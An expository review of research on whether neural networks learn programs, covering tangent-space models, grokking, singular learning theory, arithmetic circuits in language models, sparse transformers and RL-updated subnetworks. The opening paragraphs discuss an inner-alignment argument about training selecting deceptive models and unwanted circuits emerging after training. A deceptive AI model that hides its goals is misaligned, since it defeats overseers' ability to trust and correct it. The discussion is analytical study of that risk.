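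A commenter on *Parsing Abram on Gradations of Inner Alignment Obstacles* argues that this version makes the safety argument more worrying. If training picks at random among the candidates that fit the data, a deceptive one is as likely to be chosen as any other. The commenter expects deceptive candidates to outnumber well-behaved ones but does not say why, and the post's author asks for an argument. Choosing at random among them would also normally produce poor results on new data. Wentworth himself points out that the initial set of candidates must favour functions that generalise, or neural networks would not work. Any such bias could also change the proportion of deceptive candidates.

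In the comments on Wentworth's post, Vanessa Kosoy proposed testing this directly by finding the best function in the tangent space of a random network and comparing it with the result of ordinary training. According to interstice, researchers had already made this comparison. The tangent-space solutions were generally somewhat worse, but the tasks were mostly ones that older methods could handle.

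*NTK/GP Models of Neural Nets Can't Learn Features*, a reply posted four days after Wentworth's, raises the more basic objection that neurons in the tangent-space picture don't learn new features. (NTK stands for neural tangent kernel, the mathematical theory behind that picture.) A very wide network's output is the sum of contributions from many neurons. With 10,000 neurons, each contribution needs to change by only about one ten-thousandth for the output to change by 1. As the width grows towards infinity, the output can learn the task while the function each neuron computes stays the same. But real networks develop neurons that detect curves, parts of grammar or cats, and engineers rely on this when they adapt a trained network to a new task. The tangent-space picture would require these detectors to exist at the start, which Wentworth finds implausible.

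Wentworth accepted the mathematics but not the interpretation. He suggested that features might be combinations of neurons, which could change even if individual neurons do not, and he asked for experiments. The reply's author answered that nearly all such combinations stay fixed too.

Grokking gives another reason to doubt that the tangent space contains the circuits that matter. Kumar and colleagues argue that a grokking network first fits its training data in the lazy regime, where the linear approximation holds, and generalises only after its features have changed. If they are right, the tangent space at initialisation describes how the network memorises, but the general circuit develops after the linear approximation has stopped holding. An unwanted circuit could develop in the same way, so a network that is safe at initialisation might not be safe after training.

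## What it means for continuous weights to hold a discrete program

In modular addition, training seems to build most of the general circuit rather than find it ready-made in the random network. It is not obvious why small gradient steps would build anything like a program, or what it means for a list of real numbers to contain one. Furman (2026) makes a broad case in *Deep learning as program synthesis* that neural networks do learn programs, and explains what the case still lacks.

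### The program-synthesis argument

Program synthesis is the search for a program that fits given data. Its theoretical ideal is Solomonoff induction, which Ray Solomonoff proposed in the 1960s. It considers every program that could have produced the data and gives a program of ℓ bits a weight of 2^(−ℓ), so a program ten bits longer counts about a thousandth as much. No computer can do this exactly, and even approximate versions take exponential time. Furman hypothesizes that deep learning works because it does something similar with a feasible amount of computation.

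Furman uses "program" to mean a solution composed of simple pieces that each use only a few inputs. A lookup table is not a program in this sense, because it handles the whole input at once. Furman compares a network's architecture to a programmable chip, which is a generic grid of components, and the trained weights to the settings that turn the grid into a particular circuit.

The direct evidence comes from networks that researchers have reverse-engineered, such as the modular-addition transformer and the image classifier InceptionV1. In InceptionV1, neurons that respond to cars receive their input from neurons that respond to wheels, windows and car bodies.

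The indirect evidence for the hypothesis is that it would explain three puzzles. Approximating an arbitrary function of a million pixels would take an impossibly large network, but a function that breaks down into small steps needs far fewer weights. A network that generalises from correctly labelled images can also memorise random labels, as one would expect if training finds a simple program only where one exists. Networks with different designs often develop similar internal representations. Each puzzle might have another explanation, and Furman accepts that together they do not prove the hypothesis.

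The argument relies heavily on grokking because it is the clearest example of a network changing its method. Furman calls grokking a single toy example and says it proves only that networks can learn algorithms. He adds that weight decay explains the preference for the algorithm in this case, but that it is unclear how far that explanation extends.

The example also shows that what counts as simple depends on the machine. On an ordinary computer, the shortest program for modular addition adds two numbers and takes the remainder. The network uses cosines instead, since they produce large logits from small weights. If training is a search for simple programs here, the relevant measure of simplicity is closer to weight norm than to code length.

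Most trained networks look nothing like readable programs. Furman answers this objection by citing a study in which researchers applied neuroscience methods to a microprocessor running Atari games. They could not work out how it functioned, even though it was executing programs. An unreadable network therefore neither refutes nor supports the hypothesis. To test the hypothesis on such networks, researchers need a way to detect program structure without first reading the program.

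### What the commenters disputed

A commenter with a doctorate in program synthesis objected that the thesis was nearly empty, since any program can be seen as a complicated curve and any learning as curve-fitting. Furman answered that the interesting claim is the converse. Fitting a polynomial is not a search over programs, because the practitioner has already restricted the answer to polynomials. A neural network can represent almost any efficient computation, yet training still tends to find solutions that generalise. The commenter then found the thesis plausible, but expected networks to be about as modular as living things and their solutions to be "simple-ish" but not the simplest.

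Another commenter, Artemy, pointed out that all networks with the same architecture have the same number of weights, so none is a shorter program than another. He suggested that training must be finding simple functions rather than short programs. Furman replied that there is a level between the weights and the function, the effective program. Two networks can compute the same function in different ways, and gradient descent will then update them differently, because their gradients differ even though their losses are equal.

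This reply explains why the method matters during training, but it depends on a notion of "effective program" that Furman admits is hard to define. Artemy also observed that architecture and data augmentation affect how well networks generalise, which a general preference for simple programs would not by itself explain.

### No sharp boundary between programs

Furman calls the difficulty of defining a program in terms of weights the representation problem. One might try to divide the space of possible weights into regions, one for each program. But suppose that a network's output is

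main(x) + t · extra(x)

where t is a single weight and "extra" is a subroutine. At t = 1 the network uses the subroutine, and at t = 0 it does not. As t falls from 1 to 0, the output changes smoothly, and no value along the way is a natural place to say that one program has become another.

In the simulation by Varma and colleagues, strength shifts between the memorised answers and the general rule in the same way, since both are active throughout.

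### Why a local search should find programs

The search problem is to explain how gradient descent finds programs efficiently using only local information. Furman speculates that the answer lies in how weights map to functions. Common losses are convex in the network's outputs, so a straight path through function space from a bad solution to a better one has no barrier. If the weights allow nearly straight paths through function space, and simple programs lie on the way to more complex ones, training could build a program step by step. The alternating procedure of Kunin and colleagues, which adds features one at a time, shows something similar in two-layer networks.

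Sparse parity, in which the answer is the product of k out of 40 inputs, shows the limits of such a search. Any choice of inputs takes at most 40 bits to specify, so all these programs are short. A Bayesian learner, which weighs every possibility against the data, would need only about 40 random examples, since each one rules out about half of the remaining choices. But a commenter named Mixa noted that the number of steps networks need grows roughly as nᵏ for n inputs. With k = 3 there are 9,880 choices, and with k = 20 there are about 138 billion.

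Mixa also described an experiment in which networks had to combine the answers to several simple image questions. Learning stalled at around four questions without training on the separate answers, but networks given that training could handle up to twenty.

Furman agreed that the gap is substantial and gave the example of pseudorandom functions, which are short programs whose output looks random. A Bayesian learner could find one, because some setting of a large network's weights computes it. If gradient descent could find one in a reasonable time, it would break standard cryptography. Furman also cited work showing that what a network learns early affects what it can learn later, unlike in Bayesian learning. Gradient descent therefore favours programs that it can reach in useful stages, and it may not find a short program that has no such stages.

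### Weights that can change without changing the function

Furman suggests that singular learning theory may help with the representation problem. This is a branch of statistics, founded by Sumio Watanabe, for models in which different weights can give the same function. Consider a neuron that outputs

b · ReLU(ax + c)

for inputs x between 0 and 1. If a = 1 and c = −2, the quantity inside ReLU is always negative and the neuron always outputs zero. It is a dead neuron, and small changes to a, b or c have no effect. If a = 1 and c = 0 instead, the neuron works, but multiplying a and c by 1.1 and dividing b by 1.1 still leaves its output unchanged. Three weights then do the work of two.

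A degeneracy is a direction in which the weights can move without changing the function. Degeneracies let the effective size of a network vary while its number of weights stays the same. In the earlier example, once t reaches 0, the weights inside the unused subroutine can change without affecting the function. The two programs therefore differ in local geometry, even though the weights can move continuously from one to the other.

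Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, measure this geometry by counting the nearby weight settings that are almost as good as the best one. Let V(ε) be the volume of weight settings near a minimum whose loss is within ε of it. As ε approaches zero,

V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ · (−ln ε)^(m−1)

where c is a constant and m is a whole number called the multiplicity. The exponent λ is the local learning coefficient. If the loss rises quadratically in all d directions, λ is d/2. A smaller λ means that more of the nearby settings work, so it takes less precision to specify a good one. Halving a small error requires about λ extra bits.

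The calculation is easy for a network with two weights, a and b, that outputs abx for input x. Let the right answer always be 0 and the average of x² be 1. The mean squared error is then a²b², which is zero whenever either weight is zero. These solutions form two lines that cross at the origin. The origin is a singularity, a point where the set of solutions is not a smooth curve.

To find λ there, measure the part of the square from −1 to 1 in which a²b² < ε, or equivalently |ab| < √ε. If |a| is below √ε, every b is allowed. For larger values, |b| must be below √ε/|a|. Adding up the two parts gives

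V(ε) = 4√ε + 4√ε ln(1/√ε) = 4√ε (1 + ½ ln(1/ε))

so λ is ½ and m is 2. With the ordinary bowl-shaped loss a² + b², the region is a circle of area πε, so λ is 1. In the degenerate network, two weights therefore count as one. The table also includes a²b⁴, which Lau and colleagues use as their example of a more degenerate loss.

| Loss | Share of the square within ε = 0.01 | Within ε = 0.0001 | Within ε = 0.000001 | λ |
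|---|---|---|---|---|
| a² + b² | 0.79% | 0.0079% | 0.000079% | 1 |
| a²b² | 33% | 5.6% | 0.79% | ½ |
| a²b⁴ | 53% | 19% | 6.2% | ¼ |

### Why a Bayesian learner prefers degenerate solutions

A Bayesian learner does not settle on one set of weights. It spreads probability over all of them according to how well they explain the data, so a solution with many good neighbours receives more probability. For n examples, the probability near a solution is roughly e^(−F), where

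F = nL + λ ln n

and L is the solution's average loss on the data. If two solutions fit equally well and their learning coefficients differ by 2, then with 1,000 examples the region around the more degenerate one is about 1,000², or a million, times as probable. This ignores smaller terms in the formula, which can matter in practice.

The formula also allows the favoured solution to change suddenly. Suppose the more degenerate of two solutions has a λ that is lower by 5 but a loss that is higher by 0.01. It is favoured up to about 4,200 examples. Beyond that, most of the probability moves to the more accurate solution, even though every quantity in the formula varies smoothly with the weights.

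This preference is related to the one in Solomonoff induction. In *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals*, Troiani and Murfet (2026) prove that, for a broad class of models, Solomonoff's method assigns the data a code length of at most nL + λ ln n, plus one smaller term and a constant. Their proof constructs a program that chooses a coarse cell in the space of weights and divides it more finely as data arrive. At step t, rounding the weights to the centre of the current cell changes the log of the predicted probability by at most 1/t². These errors sum to at most π²/6, so rounding changes the total probability by a factor of at most 5.2, however much data there is.

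The proof shows how discrete programs can stand in for real-valued weights, because only a limited number of the weights' digits matter. With 10,000 examples, the λ ln n term is about 13 bits for λ = 1 and 3 bits for λ = ¼. The result is only an upper bound, since an unrelated program might describe the same data more briefly. It also does not show that the weights are internally structured like a program.

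### Programs as points in a smooth space

Murfet and Troiani (2025), in *Programs as Singularities*, look for that structure by starting with programs, represented as Turing machines, the standard mathematical model of a computer. Each machine has a table of rules that specifies what to write, which state to enter and which way to move for every combination of symbol and state. Murfet and Troiani replace each entry in the table with probabilities over the possible symbols, states and moves. An ordinary machine is a corner of the resulting smooth space, and nearby points are versions of that machine that occasionally depart from its rules.

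They measure error by squaring the probability of a wrong answer and averaging over inputs. The curvature of this error H at the exact machine is

½ ∂²H/∂wᵢ∂wⱼ = average over x of gᵢ(x) gⱼ(x)

where gᵢ(x) is the number of ways in which a single misreading of type i leads to a wrong answer on input x. If a machine handles two kinds of input with separate rules, no input is affected by misreadings of both sets. The corresponding products are zero, so the separation is visible in the curvature.

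Their worked example is a machine that checks whether a string of As and Bs contains an A. It has six rules with five possible misreadings each, which makes 30 directions. They run it for two steps on the six strings of one or two letters. In 24 of the 30 directions, a single misreading never causes an error. For instance, what the machine writes after finding an A makes no difference. Of the other six misreadings, three can cause errors only on the string BA, so together they contribute one curved direction. With the other three, that makes four curved directions out of 30.

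Two machines that always give the same answers can therefore have different geometry, and a Bayesian learner can assign a higher probability to one than to the other. This partly solves the representation problem, because it identifies a program by the geometry around a point instead of by a region with a border.

However, the geometry depends on the universal machine that runs the program. If that machine has a built-in shortcut for part of the calculation, the geometry doesn't show the structure of that part. Murfet and Troiani also designed their smooth space so that its geometry would reflect how programs run, and they expect that most other smooth versions would not reflect this in such detail. It is still a hypothesis that the geometry of a neural network's weights does.

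### From Bayesian theory to gradient descent

Gradient descent follows a single path and does not measure volumes. *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* (2024) describes Bayesian learning as the best understood way of training singular models. Furman gives an informal reason to expect gradient descent to favour degenerate solutions too. The gradient is zero along a degenerate direction and weak near one, so a network that reaches such a region tends to stay there. But a network can also get stuck in a region where its solution is poor.

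Researchers can at least measure degeneracy in networks trained the usual way. Lau and colleagues estimate λ by running further training steps with added noise, keeping the weights close to their trained values, and recording the average rise in loss. With ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum all gave a lower estimated λ and higher test accuracy, even though most networks reached almost zero training loss. A Bayesian learner has no learning rate or batch size, so the Bayesian theory alone does not predict these effects.

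Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers*, tracked the estimate of degeneracy throughout training in a small language model and in a transformer that learned linear regression from examples in its input. They divided training into stages according to how the estimate changed, and found that the stages coincided with changes in the networks' internal structure and behaviour. This timing suggests that degeneracy and development are linked, but does not show that one causes the other.

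### Discrete weights do not make the algorithm clearer

*Mechanistic Interpretability of Binary and Ternary Transformers* (Li, 2024) tested whether restricting weights to a few values helps, as it might if the difficulty comes from continuous weights. The task was addition modulo 113, and the model was a one-layer transformer with the same dimensions as the one used by Nanda and colleagues. In the binary version, the weights of the middle layers could only be −1 or 1. In the ternary version, they could also be 0. Training adjusted underlying real numbers and rounded them, using a straight-through estimator as edge-popup does.

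The binary and ternary networks both learned periodic structure with a few key frequencies, much like the ordinary network, rather than the simpler discrete algorithm Li had hoped discrete weights would produce. They also grokked only with weight decay. The binary network was harder to interpret because its Fourier components were much noisier, and single-frequency formulas explained less of its neurons' behaviour. The ternary network fell between the binary and ordinary networks.

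One likely reason is that a smooth wave is difficult to build from weights that can take only two values. Whether the weights are discrete is separate from whether the algorithm is, and here the discrete weights made the algorithm's discreteness harder to see. The ordinary network had already learned an algorithm based on a few frequencies without discrete weights.

The test was incomplete because Li could not get the network to train when the embedding and output tables were also binary. Li left those tables at full precision, so the waves in them could take any values. Li also did not establish exactly which algorithm the networks learned.

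### Structure that is sharp only in the limit

Most of the discrete structure in trained networks is only approximate. Weight decay never makes a weight exactly zero, and frequency competition leaves a single frequency only in the limit of infinitely small initial weights. The local learning coefficient is defined in the limit as ε approaches zero, so it is a poor test of structure that is only nearly discrete.

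Suppose a network has two weights, a and b, and its loss is a² + δ²b² with δ = 0.001. Because b has some effect on the loss, λ is 1, and by the strict definition the network has two effective weights. But for any tolerance ε well above one millionth, b can take any value from −1 to 1, and the volume of weights with loss below ε grows as √ε, as if a were the only weight. A Bayesian learner would need on the order of a million examples before b made a noticeable difference, so for most practical purposes the network has one effective weight.

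Digital electronics relies on the same kind of approximation. The voltage on a wire varies continuously, but engineers treat it as a 0 or a 1 because the circuit responds the same way to a wide range of voltages. By this standard, approximate structure in a network counts as discrete if removing everything else leaves the network's behaviour intact and a wide range of cut-offs identifies the same structure.

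The modular-addition transformer passes the first test, since deleting all but five frequencies from its logits lowered the test loss. It mostly passes the second. Its embedding has a sixth sizeable frequency that the later layers hardly use, so the count is five or six depending on which layers one examines, far below 56.

Winning tickets are a weaker example of discrete structure because the trained network does not determine a single mask. The experimenter chooses how much to prune, and each choice leaves a different set of connections. In Lenet, tickets with 51%, 21% and 3.6% of the weights all matched the full network.

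Because there is no sharp boundary between programs, it is harder to say when a network changed programs during training than to say which one it runs at the end. After 40,000 steps, the transformer that Nanda and colleagues trained clearly uses the trigonometric algorithm. At step 5,000 it contains part of that algorithm but also relies on memorised answers, and there may be no fact about which of the two programs it is running.

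## What is found in large models

The main modular-addition transformer had about 227,000 weights and was trained on one task. A large language model has billions of weights and learns to add as a by-product of predicting text, so its solution could be quite different. Arithmetic is still good for comparing the two, because several groups have worked out parts of how language models add, and some of them studied the same model.

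### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, tested three models with six to eight billion weights on all 10,000 sums of two integers from 0 to 99. GPT-J answered 80.5% correctly, Pythia-6.9B 77.2%, and Llama3.1-8B 98.0%.

Each model reads a number in this range as a single symbol, as the small networks did, and represents it internally as a long list of values. Kantamneni and Tegmark took the Fourier transform of these lists in GPT-J and found strong waves that repeat every 2, 5 and 10 numbers. They also found a direction along which the numbers from 0 to 99 lie almost in a straight line. A circle combined with a line makes a helix, so they modelled the representation of a number a as a weighted sum of

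a, cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T), for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

The circles work for ordinary addition much as they do for modular addition. In 36 + 59, for example, 36 lies at 0.6 of a turn on the circle with T = 10, and 59 lies at 0.9. These add up to 1.5 turns, which is the same position as half a turn, where every number ending in 5 lies. On the circle with T = 100, the turns add up to 0.95, which is the position of both 95 and 195, and the straight line distinguishes those two.

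In the modular-addition networks, the key frequencies varied with the random seed because all frequencies suit the task equally well. Particular periods suit decimal numbers better than others, and Kantamneni and Tegmark found the same periods useful in all three language models.

To test whether GPT-J uses the helix, they ran it on a sum with a different first number, replaced that number's internal representation with the one for a, and measured how much the correct answer's logit rose. They then repeated the test with only the part of the representation that the helix describes. The table gives the rise at the best layer. The third column gives the rise for principal component analysis, a standard statistical summary, with as many components as the helix.

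| Task | Full representation | Statistical summary | Helix |
|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 8.34 | 6.13 | 7.21 |
| a − 23 | 7.45 | 6.16 | 7.05 |
| a ÷ 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 5.24 | 4.55 |
| a × 1.5 | 7.86 | 6.65 | 5.16 |
| a modulo 2 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.11 |
| solve x − a = 0 | 6.70 | 4.77 | 4.56 |

For addition, the helix has 86% of the effect of the full representation. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no such effect, so the fit's flexibility alone does not explain the result. On three of the other tasks the statistical summary did better, which suggests that the representation contains structure the helix leaves out.

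GPT-J adds two numbers, a and b, in stages. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the helices for a and b to the position of the equals sign. Neurons in layers 14 to 18 turn them into a helix for a + b, and neurons in layers 19 to 27 convert that into logits. When Kantamneni and Tegmark kept 1% of the neurons and fixed the rest at their average values, GPT-J completed 80% of the prompts. Replacing the inputs of the neurons they kept with fitted waves preserved about three quarters of that performance.

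"Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition" concludes that the three models it studies use the clock algorithm. The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence that they represent numbers as a helix, because the researchers could not isolate the step that multiplies the coordinates of a and b, which distinguishes the clock algorithm from the pizza algorithm. In Llama3.1-8B, the most accurate of the three, the helix for a + b had less influence on the answer than in the other two.

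### A bag of heuristics

*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) also studied GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, along with two Llama3 models, and concluded that language models have no single algorithm for arithmetic. It covered addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, and did most of its analysis on Llama3-8B.

The circuit consists of the parts of the model found to matter. With everything else fixed at its average value, the circuit scored 0.96 for the relative strength of the correct answer's logit, on a scale from 0 (all parts fixed) to 1 (the intact model). In the second half of the model, about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough.

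Many of these neurons follow simple rules. For the problem 226 − 68, one neuron responds because the result lies between 150 and 180 and raises the logits of all answers in that range. Another might respond because the first number is even. Together, the neurons give 158 the highest total, though no single neuron determines the answer. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics".

They wrote definitions of the rules and checked each neuron against them automatically. For each operation, 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons matched at least one rule. Switching off all the neurons for one rule lowered accuracy on the problems that rule applies to by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%, and had less effect on other problems. It is not surprising that accuracy didn't fall further, since several rules support each answer.

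The problems that the model got wrong had more matching neurons on average than those it got right, so the errors did not result from a shortage of rules. However, the matching neurons contributed slightly less in total to the correct answer's logit on the problems it got wrong.

Nikankin and colleagues also followed Pythia-6.9B through training, from step 23,000 to step 143,000. The rules accumulated gradually, and the neurons that kept their rules to the end accounted for an average of 79% of the rules' total effect at each checkpoint. In grokking, one mechanism replaces another, but they found no sign of this. However, the model could already do arithmetic at step 23,000, so they would have missed any earlier replacement.

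### An approximate path and an exact one

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced how the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku does addition. They trained artificial units, called features, to imitate the model's neurons with only a few features active at a time, then traced how the features influence each other on a single problem.

For 36 + 59, one path estimates the size of the answer by combining "near 36" and "near 60" into "near 92". A parallel path works out the last digit exactly, using a feature that responds to a number ending in 6 plus one ending in 9. Together, the two paths give 95.

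The feature for 6 + 9 works like an entry in a memorised addition table. Such entries are necessary because a neuron cannot detect a sum in one step. Suppose a neuron receives f(a) from the first number and g(b) from the second, and responds when the total is positive. Since

[f(1) + g(4)] + [f(2) + g(3)] = [f(1) + g(3)] + [f(2) + g(4)]

a neuron that responds to both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 must also respond to 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, neither of which makes 5. The small transformer faced the same obstacle when it had to combine waves in a and b into waves in a + b.

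When the researchers reversed the feature for the 6 in 36, the model answered 98 instead of 95. The size estimate stayed mostly intact and only the last digit was wrong, as one would expect if the paths are separate. Reversing the feature for the 9 in 59 gave 91. These experiments concern individual sums, and the imitation reproduces the neurons' output with an average error of 21.7%.

The same 6 + 9 feature also helps Haiku predict dates in academic citations. For example, adding 36 to 1959 gives 1995, the year volume 36 of the journal *Polymer* appeared. When the researchers replaced the 6 + 9 feature with one for 9 + 9, Haiku predicted 1998 instead. In this respect the feature is like a subroutine that different parts of a program can call.

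### How far the accounts agree

The percentages do not show which account is best, because some measure a rise in a logit, others the share of prompts completed, and others the loss of accuracy after damage. The accounts also overlap, since the same neuron can be part of both a Fourier method and a heuristic. A rule that detects even numbers is a wave with a period of 2, and any rule about the last digit is a sum of waves that complete whole cycles every ten numbers. A rule about the approximate size of the answer needs longer waves or the straight line.

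The overlap is incomplete because some of Haiku's features respond to sums that begin with particular digits, a pattern that the helix's four periods do not describe well. The helix seems to describe well how the models represent numbers, while the heuristics better describe what individual neurons do with them.

Whether the combination counts as an algorithm depends partly on the definition. It has separable operations, but there are many of them and they overlap, unlike the five nearly independent calculations in the small transformer. It also makes mistakes that a correct algorithm would not. For the program-synthesis argument, it is somewhere between a lookup table and a compact program.

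*Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) examines how Llama-3.1-8B calculates with hours, days and months. The model first does ordinary decimal addition using Fourier features, then converts the result, even though these tasks are modular and it could use the one-step method of the small networks. To find the month six months after August, for example, it would add 8 and 6 to get 14, then map 14 to February. The paper isolates 28 neurons that write to Fourier features of different periods. This is good evidence that a language model can share components with the small networks without sharing their algorithm, although the paper makes no claim about other models.

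*Convergent Evolution* (2026) finds Fourier structure in the number representations of many language models. Only some combinations of training data, architecture, optimiser and tokeniser (which splits text into symbols) also produce representations that let a weighted sum separate the numbers into groups. Two models can therefore have similar Fourier structure but differ in how easily later layers can use it. In models trained from scratch on addition, the tokeniser determines whether Fourier structure develops.

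Longer sums also require a mechanism for carrying digits. *Close enough?* (2026) describes an account by Wen and colleagues in which most mistakes in ten-digit additions are off by one. A carry is discrete, but the model represents it with a continuous signal, and noise can push that signal over the boundary between two digits.

### Transformers trained to be sparse

In all these studies, researchers had to find a small part of a dense model and describe it approximately. Gao and colleagues made the task easier by training models with few connections. After every training step, they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. They started with a dense network and gradually reduced the number of weights they kept.

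To find the circuit for a task, researchers learned a mask over the model's neurons and channels, fixed the masked ones at their average values, and looked for the smallest unmasked set that still performed well. As a check, they removed only the circuit from the full model, which severely damaged performance.

In the string-closing circuit, the neuron that classifies the quotation mark is positive for double quotes and negative for single ones. The circuit's main components have 41 connections to the rest of the model, but the circuit uses only nine of them.

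A second circuit determines whether a list in Python code needs one closing bracket or two. It averages an "open bracket" signal over the preceding text, and another attention head checks whether the average is above a threshold. The average falls as the text gets longer. Two open brackets among 20 symbols give an average of 0.1, but among 80 symbols they give 0.025, less than a single bracket among 20. Gao and colleagues therefore predicted that the model would fail on long nested lists, and it did. Dense models of similar ability failed in the same way.

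This successful prediction is stronger evidence than the circuit's small size, and it suggests that the dense models do something similar. The circuit also represents bracket depth by the strength of a signal, so separable operations do not require on/off signals.

The sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of comparable ability. For a model of a given size, removing more weights makes its circuits simpler but its predictions worse. Making the model larger while keeping the same number of non-zero weights improves both. Gao and colleagues have not managed to scale the models beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights while keeping the circuits interpretable.

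The researchers had to enforce sparsity, and doing so produced circuits 16 times smaller. This indicates that ordinary training does not converge on sparse connections by itself. A dense model might still perform the same operations in superposition, where each concept is spread over many neurons and each neuron contributes to many concepts, which would make the operations harder to see. Alternatively, enforcing sparsity might produce different mechanisms from those in dense models.

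Gao and colleagues have some evidence for superposition. They trained a sparse model together with "bridges" that translate between its internal signals and those of a dense model. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated that change into the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to produce the other type. A second test, on whether a line of code should end with a colon, had a weaker effect. But they had trained the sparse model to match the dense one, so these results do not show that sparse and dense models would develop the same circuits independently.

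*Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) studies dense models that were trained further to make their attention sparse. In GPT-2, the sparse circuits overlapped with the original dense ones by only 40–50%. The paper concludes that the extra training reorganises the computation as well as removing unimportant connections.

*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) finds that a substantial fraction of the non-zero weights in sparse models can be interpreted individually, which is not true of dense models. Conclusions about circuits also depend on the method used. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) compares transformers with up to 90% of their weights set to zero, treating the level of sparsity as one of the factors that could affect those conclusions.

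### The fractured representation hypothesis

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025) proposes that gradient descent usually produces badly organised networks, even when they perform well. According to its fractured entangled representation hypothesis, training tends to split a single regularity into several redundant pieces (fracture). It also mixes those pieces with parts of unrelated behaviours (entanglement), so changing one behaviour affects others.

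The idea came from research on evolving neural networks by mutation and selection. The paper's main experiment compares small networks that each draw one image, some produced by an open-ended evolutionary search and others trained by gradient descent to draw the same images. Their outputs match, but the evolved networks are much better organised internally. The comparison does not isolate the effect of gradient descent, because the evolutionary search did not start with the final image as its goal. Drawing one image is also very different from predicting text.

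*Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) takes up the hypothesis and describes the problem more formally. Two representations can be indistinguishable in normal use yet respond differently to interventions. Clock and pizza networks, for example, give the same answers until someone deletes most of their circles.

The evidence from arithmetic is mixed. A bag of heuristics looks fractured because it spreads one rule over thousands of neurons. In Llama3-8B, about 45% of the neurons that matter for each operation are specific to that operation. But Haiku uses the same 6 + 9 feature for sums and citations, and a fractured representation would lack this kind of reuse. The modular-addition transformer also shows that gradient descent with weight decay can produce a well-organised solution. The hypothesis is therefore plausible as a tendency, but networks that draw single images cannot show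 how strong that tendency is in language models.

### Weights that reinforcement learning leaves unchanged

The best-known recent evidence about subnetworks in language models comes from reinforcement learning, a late stage of training that rewards a model for better answers. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared published models before and after this stage and found that between 68.5% and 96% of each model's weights were unchanged. In DeepSeek-R1-Zero, 86% were unchanged after more than 8,000 training steps. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers, left only 6–15% unchanged.

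Reinforcement learning changed a similar share of the weights in nearly every matrix, rather than skipping whole layers. Mukherjee and colleagues then repeated two training runs from the same starting point, allowing only the weights that had changed the first time to change again. Average test accuracy was slightly higher than in the full runs (41.9% against 40.3%, and 72.2% against 69.8%). At least 90% of the final weights were identical to those from full training, and the rest differed by no more than 0.0001.

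They describe this as going beyond the lottery ticket hypothesis, because training the subnetwork reproduces the same accuracy and nearly the same model. But a winning ticket works with all other weights set to zero, whereas here the other weights keep their pretrained values and still perform most of the computation. The mask only specifies which weights may change, and it comes from a completed training run.

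If the pretrained model contains a special subnetwork for reinforcement learning, different runs should find it. Mukherjee and colleagues compared pairs of runs.

| What differed between the runs | Overlap of changed weights | Overlap expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
| Random seed | 60.5% | 36.7% |
| Training data | 26.7% | 14.6% |
| Seed, data and training method | 59.1% | 23.0% |

The overlap is the share of the first run's changed weights that also changed in the second run. It is well above chance but far from complete.

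Sparse changes also occur outside reinforcement learning. Supervised training on the model's own successful answers left 91% of the weights unchanged, while a method usually grouped with reinforcement learning left only about 7% unchanged when the training examples were unlike the model's own outputs. Mukherjee and colleagues therefore think the main cause is training on text to which the model already assigns high probability, since this requires smaller changes.

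### The role of rounding

Small changes can also disappear through rounding. The models in these experiments store weights in bfloat16, which has only two or three significant decimal digits. For example, the next number it can represent after 0.015625 is about 0.015747. A typical step in reinforcement learning is around 0.000001, so even if the computer kept a more precise copy of the weight between steps, it would take about 61 steps in the same direction to get halfway to the next number.

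*Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) attributes the unchanged weights to this rounding combined with the low learning rates that reinforcement learning needs to remain stable. It cites a finding by Shenfeld and colleagues that training entirely in 32-bit arithmetic eliminates the sparsity. *AuroraRL* (2026) also names rounding as a contributing cause and reports that less than 1% of the weights changed per step for most of an 800-step run.

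The measured share of unchanged weights also depends on how changes are counted. Mukherjee and colleagues treated two weights as equal if they differed by no more than 0.00001. Near 0.001, neighbouring bfloat16 numbers are closer together than that, so a weight could move to the next number without counting as changed. *The Path Not Taken* (2025) used a test that accounts for the number format and found that 36–92% of weights were unchanged after reinforcement learning, compared with 0.6–18.8% after supervised fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning still left more weights unchanged, but the lower end of its range was much lower than under the earlier test.

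Rounding might also explain some of the overlap between runs. Runs that start from the same pretrained model share the same small weights, and a small weight needs a smaller update to reach the next representable number. Which weights change therefore depends partly on how computers store numbers, so the pattern of changed weights does not by itself show that training selected a subnetwork.

### Random subsets also work

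Adewuyi, Okibe and Ivanov (2026), in *The Multiple Ticket Hypothesis*, tested whether it matters which weights are trained. They used reinforcement learning to train a random 1% of a model's weights and froze the other 99% at their pretrained values. They tested versions of Qwen2.5 with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights on school mathematics, harder mathematics problems and sorting names alphabetically.

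Adewuyi and colleagues tried 20 random selections of weights, and nearly all did at least as well as training every weight. Any two selections had about 0.5% of their combined weights in common, the overlap expected by chance. They conclude that a pretrained model contains a very large number of usable subsets and no single privileged one.

Training random subsets required a learning rate 100 times higher than full training. Performance stayed close to full training with as little as 0.05% of the weights, but dropped sharply at 0.01%. Training also collapsed more often with random subsets. Still, training a random subset worked better than training only the first or last layer.

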